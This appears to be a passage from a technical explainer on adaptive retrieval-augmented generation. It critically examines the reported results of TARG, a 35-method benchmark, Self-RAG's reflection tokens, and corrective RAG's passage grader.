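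Checking whether sampled answers agree can also miss errors that the model repeats. If a model wrongly named Sachin Kundalkar as the director of The White Suit every time, the samples would agree perfectly and the system wouldn't search.

### Scoring a short closed-book draft

Wang, Wei and Ling (2025), in *Retrieval as a Decision*, propose a test called TARG that takes much less computation. The model writes the first 20 tokens of an answer without any retrieved passages. The system computes an uncertainty score from this draft and retrieves once if the score exceeds a threshold τ. To search for about 10 percent of questions, a designer sets τ so that 10 percent of a development set scores above it. The method needs no training. Wang and colleagues tested three uncertainty scores.

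The entropy score is the average entropy of the 20 tokens. The variance score uses five random drafts. At each position it takes the share of drafts that differ from the most common token, and then averages over positions. The margin score uses the gap *g* between the two highest logits at each token:

margin score = (1/20) × Σ exp(−*g*/3)

A gap of *g* means the top token is e^*g* times as probable as the runner-up. The token contributes 0.79 to the sum if the two probabilities are 0.60 and 0.30, and 0.22 if they are 0.98 and 0.01.

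Wang and colleagues state that this rule makes the same decisions as a threshold on the average gap, but that is true only for a single token. Two tokens with gaps of 0 and 12 have a larger average gap than two with gaps of 5 each, but their margin score is also higher, at 0.51 compared with 0.19. This difference may well be useful, because the score can be high when the model is very unsure of one token but confident about the others.

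The main claim is that TARG is at least as accurate as retrieving for every question, while cutting retrieval by 70 to 90 percent. The table shows exact match scores, with the share of questions that triggered a search in brackets.

| Model and test set | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 60.8 | 57.6 | 61.8 (2.8%) | 62.2 (33.8%) |
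| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 20.0 | 14.6 | 22.4 (12.4%) | 23.0 (12.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Natural Questions | 38.8 | 37.4 | 39.6 (4.6%) | 39.6 (30.4%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 80.8 | 67.6 | 74.4 (52.4%) | 83.8 (0.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 35.2 | 24.8 | 28.8 (76.0%) | 36.6 (10.8%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 53.8 | 48.6 | 55.4 (13.2%) | 57.6 (0.8%) |

The claim is correct, but always retrieving is a weak baseline. Never retrieving beat it in all six rows, so removing the retriever would have cut retrieval by 100 percent and still improved accuracy. Retrieval lowered scores even on PopQA, where it had helped both GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues indexed only part of Wikipedia, which may explain why retrieval so often hurt accuracy.

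Some of the gains over never retrieving are also too large for retrieval to explain. With Llama on TriviaQA, the margin rule retrieved for only 0.1 percent of questions, which could have raised exact match by at most 0.1 points, but it rose by 3.0. On Natural Questions, exact match rose by 3.8 points with retrieval for 0.8 percent of questions. In the setup Wang and colleagues describe, the model should give the same answer whenever it doesn't retrieve, so something else must have differed between the runs.

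They also find that entropy becomes less informative as models get "sharper", meaning that they put nearly all the probability on one token, while the margin stays informative. With two candidate tokens, if the top token's probability rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, entropy falls from 0.056 to 0.001, and both values are close to zero. The margin, which is the gap between the two logits, doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, so it still distinguishes between levels of high confidence.

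The table gives this finding only limited support. Entropy did badly with Llama on TriviaQA and PopQA, but it also triggered far more searches there, and searching lowered accuracy. The fairest comparison is on Natural Questions, where entropy scored 55.4 with searches for 13 percent of questions, and a margin rule scored 57.6 with searches for about 15 percent. The explanation has even less support. Sharper predictions should lower entropy and trigger fewer searches at a fixed threshold. But on TriviaQA, with τ at 0.80 for both models, entropy triggered searches for 52.4 percent of questions with Llama, which Wang and colleagues treat as the sharper model, and 2.8 percent with Qwen.

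### Thirty-five methods on the same questions

Each of these papers reports that its own method did well, but they used different models, prompts and retrievers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested 35 methods with the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the same retriever, BM25 over Wikipedia. They used six datasets and scored the methods on ten measures: three of answer quality, two of efficiency and five of self-knowledge, meaning how well a method identifies what the model can answer without retrieval.

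Eight of the methods are recent pipelines: Adaptive-RAG, DRAGIN, SeaKR, three versions of Rowen, FLARE, and IRCoT, which searches after each reasoning step. The other 27 are general-purpose uncertainty estimates. Sixteen of these use the model's output probabilities, seven compare sampled answers, three use internal states and one combines all the others. For each estimate, the model first answers without retrieval and the system scores that answer. A small classifier, fitted on training questions, uses the score to determine whether to search. If a search is needed, the system retrieves once with the original question and the model answers again.

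The table gives the percentage of answers that contain the reference answer. Mean entropy is the average entropy of the answer's tokens, and lexical similarity measures how much sampled answers resemble one another. "Best estimate" is whichever of the 27 did best on that dataset. "Ideal" is a system that retrieves exactly when the closed-book answer is wrong.

| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
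|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 44.6 | 17.6 | 63.6 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 10.6 |
| Always retrieve once | 49.6 | 31.2 | 61.0 | 37.4 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| IRCoT | 47.8 | 26.8 | 60.8 | 45.4 | 43.8 | 13.8 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 28.6 | 62.8 | 45.4 | 41.4 | 14.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.0 | 29.8 | 66.6 | 45.6 | 43.0 | 13.4 |
| SeaKR | 40.6 | 26.8 | 65.6 | 39.8 | 42.4 | 11.8 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 49.4 | 19.6 | 65.6 | 44.4 | 35.4 | 10.2 |
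| Mean entropy | 49.8 | 31.4 | 65.0 | 37.8 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 51.2 | 31.8 | 64.6 | 37.6 | 41.0 | 10.0 |
| Best estimate | 51.2 | 31.8 | 66.2 | 38.4 | 41.4 | 10.4 |
| Ideal | 60.8 | 36.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 46.0 | 16.4 |

Each figure has a standard deviation of about 2 points, or a little less on MuSiQue. The best estimates therefore perform about as well as the best pipelines on the three datasets whose questions need one fact. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also call the results comparable on questions that need several facts, but this overstates the estimates' performance on 2WikiMultihopQA, where DRAGIN leads the best one by 7.2 points. The estimates allow only one search with the original question, which is often not enough to find several facts.

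Rowen's scores make it look better than it is. On Natural Questions, its answers contained the reference answer about as often as those from one-pass retrieval, but only 0.2 percent matched it exactly. Rowen evidently wrote long answers, which are more likely to include the right words.

The differences in cost are much larger than the differences in accuracy. These are the averages per question, from the lowest dataset to the highest:

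| Method | Model calls | Retrieval calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrieve once | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IRCoT | 2.7–4.4 | 2.7–4.4 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 1.5–5.2 | 0.5–3.6 |
| DRAGIN | 4.1–6.3 | 2.1–3.2 |
| SeaKR | 9.9–14.6 | 1.0–2.4 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 53.4–80.2 | 6.9–9.5 |
| Mean entropy | 1.3–2.0 | 0.3–1.0 |
| Lexical similarity | 1.2–2.0 | 0.2–1.0 |

The count seems to treat a batch of sampled answers as one call, which understates how much computation lexical similarity needs. Even so, computing all 27 estimates took less than an hour on Moskvoretskii and colleagues' hardware, while SeaKR took 6 hours and IRCoT took 36.

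The estimates avoided many searches only on TriviaQA and, to a lesser extent, Natural Questions. With lexical similarity, the system searched for 22 percent of questions on TriviaQA and 58 percent on Natural Questions. On the other four datasets it searched for at least 95 percent, so it hardly differed from one-pass retrieval.

### How well the signals detect missing knowledge

Moskvoretskii and colleagues scored self-knowledge with the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

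| Method | Natural Questions | SQuAD | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive-RAG | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| DRAGIN | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SeaKR | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Rowen (hybrid) | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Mean entropy | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
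| Lexical similarity | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

DRAGIN gave some of the best answers even though its signal for when to search was close to random. Across all methods, the correlation between answer quality and the signal's AUC was −0.02. DRAGIN's strength must therefore come mostly from searching several times with good queries, and much less from recognising which questions need a search.

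SeaKR's internal-state score ranked questions better than any other method in the table on the three single-fact datasets. But Moskvoretskii and colleagues kept the threshold that the original work used with Llama 2, and this threshold triggered a search for every question when they used Llama 3.1. They report that other thresholds did no better.

Mean entropy was among the most reliable signals when Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured it over the whole answer, but it did poorly when Wang and colleagues measured it over the first 20 tokens of a draft with the same Llama model. The prompt and the choice of tokens may therefore matter more than how sharp the model's predictions are.

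The study also reports accuracy, the share of questions that a method correctly classifies as known or unknown, but this can be misleading. DRAGIN's accuracy on MuSiQue was 89 percent, even though its AUC was 0.49. The model could answer only about 11 percent of those questions from memory, so a method that classified every question as unknown would have about the same accuracy.

### Transfer to other datasets

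Using an uncertainty estimate to decide when to retrieve requires a fitted classifier, and a deployed system will receive questions unlike those used to fit it. Moskvoretskii and colleagues fitted each classifier on one dataset and tested it on every other. Compared with fitting and testing on the same dataset, the average change in answer quality over all pairs ranged from a relative loss of 3.6 percent to a gain of 0.8 percent, depending on the estimate. Mean entropy gained 0.1 percent and lexical similarity lost 0.8 percent. Self-knowledge declined more than answer quality, and the systems tended to search more often.

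The small average losses are less reassuring than they look, because a classifier that searches too often loses little on most of these datasets, where the best policy is to search for nearly everything. TriviaQA is a better test, since knowing when not to search matters most there. Mean entropy lost 3.9 percent on average on TriviaQA, which would lower its score from 65.0 to about 62.4, below the 63.6 that the model gets without retrieval. A 7.2 percent gain on MuSiQue offsets this loss in the average, but that gain is less than one point, or about four questions.

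### Why simple estimates keep up

Most of the elaborate triggers, like the simple ones, start from how sure the model is of its own words. Weighting that confidence by attention or reading it from a different layer still gives no information about what the retriever will find. The ideal system's scores on Natural Questions imply that retrieval corrected 16.2 percent of answers but spoiled 11.2 percent. A perfect signal would have prevented that harm and so gained 11.2 points over one-pass retrieval, whereas the best estimate gained 1.6.

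Extra searches also add little for questions that need a single fact, and each one may retrieve a misleading passage. On SQuAD, IRCoT searched 2.7 times per question and scored 4.4 points lower than a system that retrieved once.

The setup favoured the estimates in some ways. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tried five kinds of classifier for each estimate and reported the best result, but mostly kept the pipelines at their original settings. Simple estimates depended less on the choice of classifier. Average token probability ranked near 6th for answer quality both with its best classifier and when averaged over classifiers, whereas the combination of all the estimates fell from about 11th to 26th.

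The study used a single model with 8 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether its findings apply to larger models or reasoning models. Larger models know more, so skipping a search should be worthwhile more often, and their confidence may be a better or worse guide to when to search. For reasoning models, an average over tokens would include the intermediate steps, so it may measure something quite different. All six datasets ask for short facts found in Wikipedia. They don't test long answers, specialist collections such as medical or legal files, or events after the model's training, where a model may be confident in outdated information.

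## How does Self-RAG learn to retrieve and to critique its own text?

Self-RAG changes the main language model itself, whereas the adaptive methods described so far leave it unchanged and put a rule, a threshold or a small classifier around it. Asai and colleagues trained Llama 2 to write extra tokens, called reflection tokens, between the sentences of its answer. The model can use these tokens to request a search and to rate each passage it receives and the text it has just written.

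One trained model therefore decides whether to search, whether to trust the passages and whether they support the answer. It doesn't learn to make the fourth decision, what to search for. Instead, the retriever receives the user's question and the latest sentence of the answer. When Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, a draft of the next sentence made a better query than the previous sentence, so when Self-RAG writes long answers, it may find less useful passages than it could.

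### The four reflection tokens

| Token | What the model judges | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Whether the next sentence needs outside facts | yes, no, continue |
| IsRel | Whether a passage has useful information for the question | relevant, irrelevant |
| IsSup | Whether the passage supports the sentence | fully, partially, not at all |
| IsUse | Whether the answer is a helpful response | 1 (worst) to 5 (best) |

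The value "continue" means the model can keep using the passage it already has. For a biography of the footballer Ronaldinho, Self-RAG searched once and wrote three sentences from the same passage, with "continue" before the second and third. In a sample output that Asai and colleagues published with their code, the model rates a passage as relevant, writes a sentence explaining overfitting, and rates the sentence as fully supported and the answer as a 5.

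IsSup can expose an error that the model has just made. In a biography of Rory Tapner, a British businessman, Self-RAG wrote that he had been chief executive of the bank Coutts since 2010. According to the passage, he stepped down in 2015, and the model marked its sentence as contradicted, the lowest level of support. A program could delete such a sentence or warn the reader about it.

None of the four tokens measures whether a statement is true. A high IsSup rating means only that the passage supports the sentence, and IsUse, by definition, rates how helpful and informative an answer is, regardless of its accuracy. In the Michael Shelley example, the passage was about the wrong person, and only IsRel could have flagged the mistake.

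### Making the training data

Human labels for every sentence and passage would have been expensive, so Asai and colleagues first used GPT-4 to produce labels. For each type of token, they gave it an instruction, a few worked examples and a request from their training data, usually with its answer, and had it choose the token's value. They then checked 20 labels of each type and agreed with 16 to 19 of the 20.

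Asai and colleagues used GPT-4 to label only a sample of the data. Labelling all of it this way would have cost more and made the work harder to reproduce, because OpenAI can change the model. They used the sample to train a second model, the critic, to predict GPT-4's labels. The critic started as a copy of Llama 2 7B.

| Token | Labels from GPT-4 | Critic's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 12,594 | 93.8% |
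| IsRel | 19,317 | 80.2% |
| IsSup | 11,181 | 93.5% |
| IsUse | 3,831 | 73.5% |

The critic's agreement with GPT-4 is above 90 percent for only two of the four types of token, although Asai and colleagues say this is true of most. The low figure for IsUse is fairly harmless, since the critic mostly confused 4 with 5, and people disagree about those too. IsRel is more of a concern because it has only two values, and the critic still disagreed with GPT-4 about one passage in five. Errors like these end up in the data from which the final model learns what a relevant passage looks like.

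The critic then added reflection tokens to 145,619 pairs of requests and answers. One request asks when season 7 of *The Walking Dead* came out, and the answer is October 23, 2016. The critic judged that a search would help, the retriever found a passage about the season, and the critic rated the passage and the answer. The finished training example contains, in order:

1. the question
2. a token requesting retrieval
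3. the passage
4. a token marking the passage as relevant
5. the date
6. a token marking the date as fully supported
7. a usefulness rating of 5

For a poem about a sunset, the critic added only "no retrieval" tokens and a usefulness rating.

Longer answers went through the same process sentence by sentence. If the retriever returned several passages for a sentence, the program kept one that was relevant and at least partly supported the sentence, breaking ties by retrieval score. If no passage qualified, it kept one at random along with its bad rating. In these examples of failed searches, an "irrelevant" token precedes the original sentence, which teaches the model to flag a bad passage and then write the sentence without relying on it.

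The training passages were probably better than the ones the model gets in use. When Asai and colleagues built the data, the retriever searched with both the request and the complete answer. In use, the answer hasn't been written yet, so the retriever has less information to search with.

### Training the model

The final step is ordinary next-token training. Asai and colleagues added the reflection tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and trained it to minimise

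loss = −Σ log p(token | all earlier tokens)

where the sum covers the answer and the reflection tokens but skips the retrieved passages. The model still reads each passage before it predicts what comes next. Masking the passages from the loss just means that it doesn't spend its training learning to write Wikipedia paragraphs.

After training, the model writes the ratings itself and no longer needs the critic. Training this way takes less computation than the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate reward model scores new outputs throughout training, because the critic does all its scoring beforehand. Asai and colleagues trained versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters, making three passes over the data for each on four A100 GPUs.

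Self-RAG learns when to produce the Retrieve token from labels made by GPT-4, which judged whether finding documents on the web would help produce a better response. The labels don't take into account whether Llama 2 could already answer, and the same ones were used for both sizes of the model. Self-RAG should therefore be good at telling a request for a date from a request for a poem. There is much less reason to expect it to separate the questions about who directed Black and The White Suit, only the first of which GPT-3 could answer from memory. Adaptive-RAG's labels do contain some information about what the model can answer from memory, because most of them came from running it with and without retrieval.

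### Writing an answer

Once trained, the system repeats the following steps for each sentence:

1. The model predicts the Retrieve token. If the probability of "yes" is high enough, the retriever returns several passages, five by default.
2. The model takes each passage separately, rates its relevance, writes a possible next sentence and rates that sentence.
3. The system gives every candidate sentence a score and keeps the two best versions of the answer so far.

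If step 1 doesn't trigger a search, the model writes the next sentence as an ordinary language model would. The trigger is:

search if p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)) > δ

Asai and colleagues set δ to 0.2 for most test sets, so the system searches unless the model assigns "no" at least four times the probability of "yes". For ASQA they set it to 0, so any probability of "yes" triggers a search.

Self-RAG handles each passage separately, so a bad passage, such as one about Noel Black, would affect only the candidate sentence written from it. However, no sentence can combine facts from two newly retrieved passages. A question that needs facts from both has to be answered over several sentences, with a search in between.

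Keeping more than one version of the answer is called beam search. With two versions and five passages for each, the model writes ten candidates for the next sentence, and the system again keeps the best two. The system can then recover if the sentence that looked best at first leads to a poor continuation, but it discards a lot of the text the model writes.

### Scoring the candidates

Each candidate's score adds the model's confidence to its ratings:

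score = p(sentence) + 1.0 × IsRel + 1.0 × IsSup + 0.5 × IsUse

p(sentence) is the probability of the sentence given the question, the passage and the answer so far. Each of the other terms is the probability of that token's most desirable value divided by the total probability of all its values, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the model gives 0.45 to "relevant" and 0.05 to "irrelevant", IsRel is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9. The weights are the defaults that Asai and colleagues chose.

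Suppose the system is answering a question about Joe Biden's education. It writes candidate A from a passage about his childhood in Pennsylvania and candidate B from a page about graduates of the University of Delaware. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Candidate | p | IsRel | IsSup | IsUse | Score | Score with IsSup weight at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
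| B: Biden attended the University of Delaware | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |

A's score is 0.40 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.0, and B's is 0.30 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.3, so the system keeps B. If the IsSup weight were zero, it would keep A, which is wrong despite being more probable and rated higher for relevance and usefulness. The two tie when the weight is 0.5.

Unlike FLARE, Self-RAG can catch a mistake like A's even if the model assigns a high probability to every word, because it also compares the sentence with a passage. This works only if the retriever finds a passage about Delaware and the model rates it correctly.

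The ratings carry much more weight than the sentence's probability. Together they can contribute 2.5 points, compared with at most 1 for p(sentence). If the formula is taken literally, the imbalance is even greater, because a sentence's probability is the product of its token probabilities. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give only 0.36. The system therefore chooses between long sentences almost entirely by the model's ratings of its own text. Asai and colleagues found that people who checked a small sample of the relevance and support ratings mostly agreed with them.

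An appendix to the same work defines two of the ratings more leniently. IsSup gives half credit for partial support, so a sentence with probabilities of 0.5 for full support, 0.4 for partial and 0.1 for none would score 0.7 instead of 0.5. IsUse becomes a weighted average that runs from −1 to 1. This could change which candidate is chosen, particularly when the passage supports all but one detail of a long sentence.

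The weights can change without retraining, which Asai and colleagues present as a major advantage. For a factual task, a designer might lower δ and raise the weight on IsSup. For a personal essay, searching less and giving more weight to usefulness would make more sense. A stricter option is to discard every candidate that the model marks as having no support.

On ASQA, a higher weight on IsSup improved citation precision but lowered MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely text resembles human writing. Asai and colleagues explain that longer, more fluent answers tend to contain more claims that their sources don't fully support.

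For multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, the system adds up the scores for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total, rather than keeping the single best candidate. This works like a vote among the passages, weighted by the model's ratings.

### Results against a model trained on the same data

Asai and colleagues call their evaluation zero-shot because the test prompts contained no worked examples. But the training data included questions from ASQA's training set and from ARC-Easy, the easier companion to ARC-Challenge, as well as claims to verify, which is also the task in PubHealth. Training on such data should improve any model's results on these tests, with or without reflection tokens.

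The fairest baseline is therefore a copy of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the same requests and answers, without passages or reflection tokens, and then given retrieved passages at test time. The table also includes Alpaca 7B, which started from the same Llama 2 model but was trained on different instructions. It also received retrieved passages at test time.

| Measure | Alpaca 7B | Llama 2 7B, same data | Self-RAG 7B |
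|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (rare entities) | 46.7 | 48.7 | 54.9 |
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 57.3 | 66.4 |
| PubHealth | 40.2 | 64.3 | 72.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 48.0 | 65.8 | 67.3 |
| Biographies, FactScore | 76.6 | 78.2 | 81.2 |
| ASQA, correctness | 30.9 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| ASQA, MAUVE | 57.9 | 51.2 | 74.3 |
| ASQA, citation precision | 5.5 | 5.0 | 66.9 |
| ASQA, citation recall | 7.2 | 7.5 | 67.8 |

The training data explains much of the improvement on the closed-answer tests. On PubHealth, Self-RAG beat Alpaca by 32.2 points, but the fine-tuned Llama 2 also beat Alpaca, by 24.1 points. On ARC-Challenge, reflection tokens and everything that goes with them added only 1.5 points.

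On TriviaQA, Self-RAG scores 9.1 points higher than the fine-tuned Llama 2 but only 2.3 points higher than Alpaca, so comparing it with the fine-tuned Llama 2 alone makes its advantage look too large. Among the tests of short factual questions, PopQA shows the clearest gain, with Self-RAG 6.2 points ahead of the fine-tuned Llama 2 and 8.2 ahead of Alpaca.

The FactScore result needs a little caution, because the measure doesn't penalise a short biography for leaving things out. The 13-billion-parameter version of Self-RAG scored 80.2, slightly lower than the 7-billion version's 81.2. Asai and colleagues attribute such cases to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter text that sticks closely to its sources.

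### Better citations without more correct answers

On ASQA, Self-RAG's answers were no more correct than the baselines', though its citations were much better. Alpaca 13B scored 34.8 for correctness and Self-RAG 13B scored 31.7, which contradicts Asai and colleagues' claim that Self-RAG performs best among open models on all tasks.

Part of the difference in citations comes from how the systems produce them. Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage, so it always has a passage to cite. The baselines received several passages at once and an instruction to add numbered citations, and the fine-tuned Llama 2 was trained without passages or citations. Its 5.0 percent citation precision seems to result mainly from its failure to follow the citation format.

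ChatGPT is a more informative comparison because it could follow the instruction. With retrieved passages, it reached 65.1 percent citation precision and 76.6 percent recall, against 66.9 and 67.8 percent for Self-RAG 7B. ChatGPT's answers were also considerably more correct, scoring 40.7. Matching its citation precision with a 7-billion-parameter model was still an achievement in 2023, but Self-RAG's advantage over a capable model is far smaller than 60 points.

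The ASQA results also provide little evidence about adaptive timing, because Self-RAG ran with the threshold δ set to 0 and so searched throughout the answer. Any gains came from its training and from selecting among candidates. Even the threshold of 0.2 used for most other tests was meant to encourage frequent retrieval.

To test timing, Asai and colleagues varied δ on PubHealth and PopQA. Searching less often lowered accuracy only a little on PubHealth but considerably more on PopQA, which makes sense because PopQA covers rare entities that a small model doesn't know. Like Jiang and colleagues, they didn't include a budget-matched baseline, so the results don't show that the model could identify which searches were unnecessary.

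Self-RAG also seldom answers from memory. On PopQA and TriviaQA, only 2 percent of its correct answers were missing from the retrieved passages, compared with 15 to 20 percent for the other models in the comparison. This makes its answers easier to check against their sources, but it also suggests that Self-RAG makes little use of its own memory when the retriever fails. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT without retrieval did better than either version of Self-RAG.

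### Which parts of the method matter?

Asai and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, in versions trained on 50,000 examples to save time. They tested these versions on PopQA, PubHealth and 150 questions from ASQA.

Two of the changes affected training. One version learned from requests and answers alone, and another from examples that always included the top passage but no reflection tokens. Both did much worse than Self-RAG across the tests. Asai and colleagues take this as evidence that training with the retriever and the critic accounts for much of the gain.

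The other changes kept the same trained model but altered how the system used it. Always using only the top passage caused large drops on PopQA and ASQA. Removing IsSup from the score lowered results on ASQA, where citations matter most. Another change turned retrieval off entirely, and another made the system search only when the model wrote "yes", instead of using the threshold. The Self-RAG paper concludes that every component plays an important role.

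These tests don't quite isolate the value of self-critique. A system that uses only the top passage loses the ratings, but it also reads fewer passages, so it has fewer chances to find the answer. A cleaner test would keep all the passages and candidates but set the three weights to zero, so that the candidates are ranked by p(sentence) alone. If the system still did nearly as well, the benefit would come from having several candidates, not from rating them. Removing IsSup alone is a partial version of this test, and its effect on ASQA is some evidence that the support rating is useful.

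More training data also helped. Asai and colleagues compared models trained on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000 and about 150,000 examples. Accuracy on PopQA and citation precision on ASQA kept rising, while results on PubHealth improved less. The Llama 2 model without reflection tokens didn't improve in the same way between 50,000 and 150,000 examples, so learning to use the tokens seems to take more data than learning the tasks.

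### Self-RAG on a model without the training

Asai and colleagues describe Self-RAG as a framework that can train "an arbitrary LM", so it should work on any language model, but only once that model has been through the training. In *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Self-RAG's procedure on a model without this training, a plain Llama 2 7B, and on the model that Asai and colleagues had trained. They compared each with one-pass retrieval.

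| Model | Method | PopQA | Biographies | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Llama 2 7B | One-pass | 50.5 | 44.9 | 48.9 | 43.4 |
| Plain Llama 2 7B | Self-RAG | 29.0 | 32.2 | 0.7 | 23.9 |
| Trained Self-RAG 7B | One-pass | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Trained Self-RAG 7B | Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |

The last row repeats the original results. On the plain model, Self-RAG did worse than one-pass retrieval on every test, by 21.5 points on PopQA. Yan and colleagues say this is because the plain model never learned to produce the reflection tokens.

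Every later step depends on the model having learned what those tokens mean. The trigger divides the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and the ratings make up most of each candidate's score. Without that training, these numbers would be meaningless, and the system would choose between sentences more or less at random. It could easily prefer one written from an irrelevant passage. The 0.7 percent on PubHealth must have another cause, because even guessing between true and false would do far better. The model presumably failed to give a readable verdict at all.

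This was a rival team's reproduction, and Asai and colleagues never claimed that the procedure would work on an untrained model. Still, a developer who switches to a newer model must train it to use Self-RAG, whereas FLARE or a simple uncertainty threshold needs at most a new setting.

The trained model's two rows also let us separate the effect of training from that of the procedure. On PopQA, the full procedure gained only 2.1 points over one-pass retrieval with the same trained model, so most of Self-RAG's lead over untrained baselines on that test doesn't come from the reflection tokens it writes while answering. Yan and colleagues found that the full procedure also took roughly twice as long to run.

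The gains on the other tests are much larger, at 33.4 points on PubHealth and 22.0 on biographies. Some of this may be because the model learned to read passages surrounded by reflection tokens, which one-pass retrieval leaves out. Without them, it did worse on PubHealth than the plain Llama 2.

The baseline scores are themselves uncertain. For plain Llama 2 7B with retrieved passages, Asai and colleagues reported 38.2 on PopQA, while Yan and colleagues reported 50.5 even though they reused Self-RAG's retrieval results. For biographies, the two groups reported 78.0 and 44.9 respectively. Differences in prompts or generation details may explain these gaps. The PopQA gap is about twice Self-RAG's lead over the fine-tuned Llama 2, and Self-RAG beats the higher baseline score by only 4.4 points.

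Yan and colleagues also imitated a worse retriever by removing some of the accurate passages at random, and Self-RAG's score on PopQA fell as they did so. This would be expected of a model that takes 98 percent of its correct answers from the passages. Their own method, which can also be combined with Self-RAG, tries to repair the retrieved material before the model reads it.

### A comparison from 2026 on rare facts

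Self-RAG still serves as a baseline for newer methods. In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) tested it on relation completion, where a system receives one entity and a relation and must supply the other entity, such as the place where the architect Bruno Zevi studied. They phrased the tasks as ordinary questions and gave Self-RAG ten passages from Wikipedia.

Their own method, RC-RAG, requires no training. It gives the retriever several wordings of the relation, so that a search for where someone was "educated" also finds pages that mention an "alma mater". GPT-4o-mini then summarises the passages, and an unmodified model answers from the summary. The table shows exact-match scores on WikiData5M, a set of facts that they sorted by how often each fact's two entities appear in the same sentence of the collection.

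| Method | Frequent | Medium | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat, closed-book | 38.8 | 16.4 | 7.8 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 60.8 | 52.6 | 43.0 |
| RC-RAG with Llama 2 7B chat | 60.8 | 63.8 | 52.8 |

Self-RAG and RC-RAG scored the same on frequent pairs, but on rare pairs Self-RAG's score was 17.8 points lower and RC-RAG's was 8.0 points lower. Self-RAG still scored 43.0 on rare pairs, far above the 7.8 of a similar model without retrieval, so most of its score there came from retrieval.

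The gap on rare pairs is what one would expect from a system that never rewrites its queries. If only a few passages mention a fact, and they use different words from the question, the retriever may return none of them. Self-RAG can then mark every retrieved passage as irrelevant, but it cannot try another query. In a separate check by Alam and colleagues, adding paraphrases to a keyword search raised the share of retrieved passages that expressed the right relation from 19.5 to 29.5 percent.

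Better queries probably explain only part of RC-RAG's lead. With Mistral 7B, removing the paraphrases from retrieval lowered exact match from 64.8 to 63.5, and removing them from every stage lowered it to 61.2. RC-RAG also uses GPT-4o-mini to read the passages, while Self-RAG uses only a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether training on reflection tokens is worthwhile.

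Self-RAG's need for retraining becomes a disadvantage as stronger models appear. Alam and colleagues raised RC-RAG's overall score on WikiData5M from 59.1 to 64.5 by replacing Llama 2 with Mixtral, a stronger open model, without training anything. A Self-RAG user would have to train Mixtral on the reflection tokens before making the same change.

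## How does corrective RAG grade its passages and replace bad ones?

Corrective RAG (CRAG) uses a small grading model to score retrieved passages before the main model reads them. Depending on the scores, the system filters the passages, replaces them with text from the web, or combines the two. Yan and colleagues proposed the method in the paper that also tested Self-RAG on a plain model. An unrelated benchmark is also called CRAG.

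Corrective RAG changes only the main model's input, so the main model needs no special training. Like one-pass retrieval, it searches for every question, even when the model could have answered from memory. It then decides whether to trust the passages and, if not, what to search for next, but it doesn't check the finished answer.

### The grader and its two thresholds

The passage grader is a fine-tuned T5-large, an older language model with 0.77 billion parameters, about a ninth the size of Self-RAG's critic. It takes the question and one passage and returns a relevance score between −1 and 1. It runs once for each passage the retriever supplies, usually ten per question.

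The training labels required no human work. PopQA records the title of the Wikipedia page about each question's subject, and Yan and colleagues used those titles to find relevant passages, which they labelled 1. They gave the label −1 to passages that resembled the question but were not relevant. They trained on the PopQA questions outside the 1,399 they used for testing. They acknowledge that the positive labels are imperfect, since a passage from the right page may not contain the answer. For the question "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", a paragraph about Feilden's parents could count as relevant.

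Once the grader has scored all ten passages, the system compares the scores with an upper and a lower threshold and takes one of three actions:

- **Correct:** at least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system filters the retrieved passages and uses what remains.
- **Incorrect:** every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** neither condition holds. The system filters the retrieved passages, searches the web as well, and joins the results.

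The thresholds are 0.59 and −0.99 on PopQA, 0.5 and −0.91 on PubHealth and ARC-Challenge, and 0.95 and −0.91 for biographies. Yan and colleagues say only that they set these values empirically. Anyone applying the method to a new collection has to find new ones.

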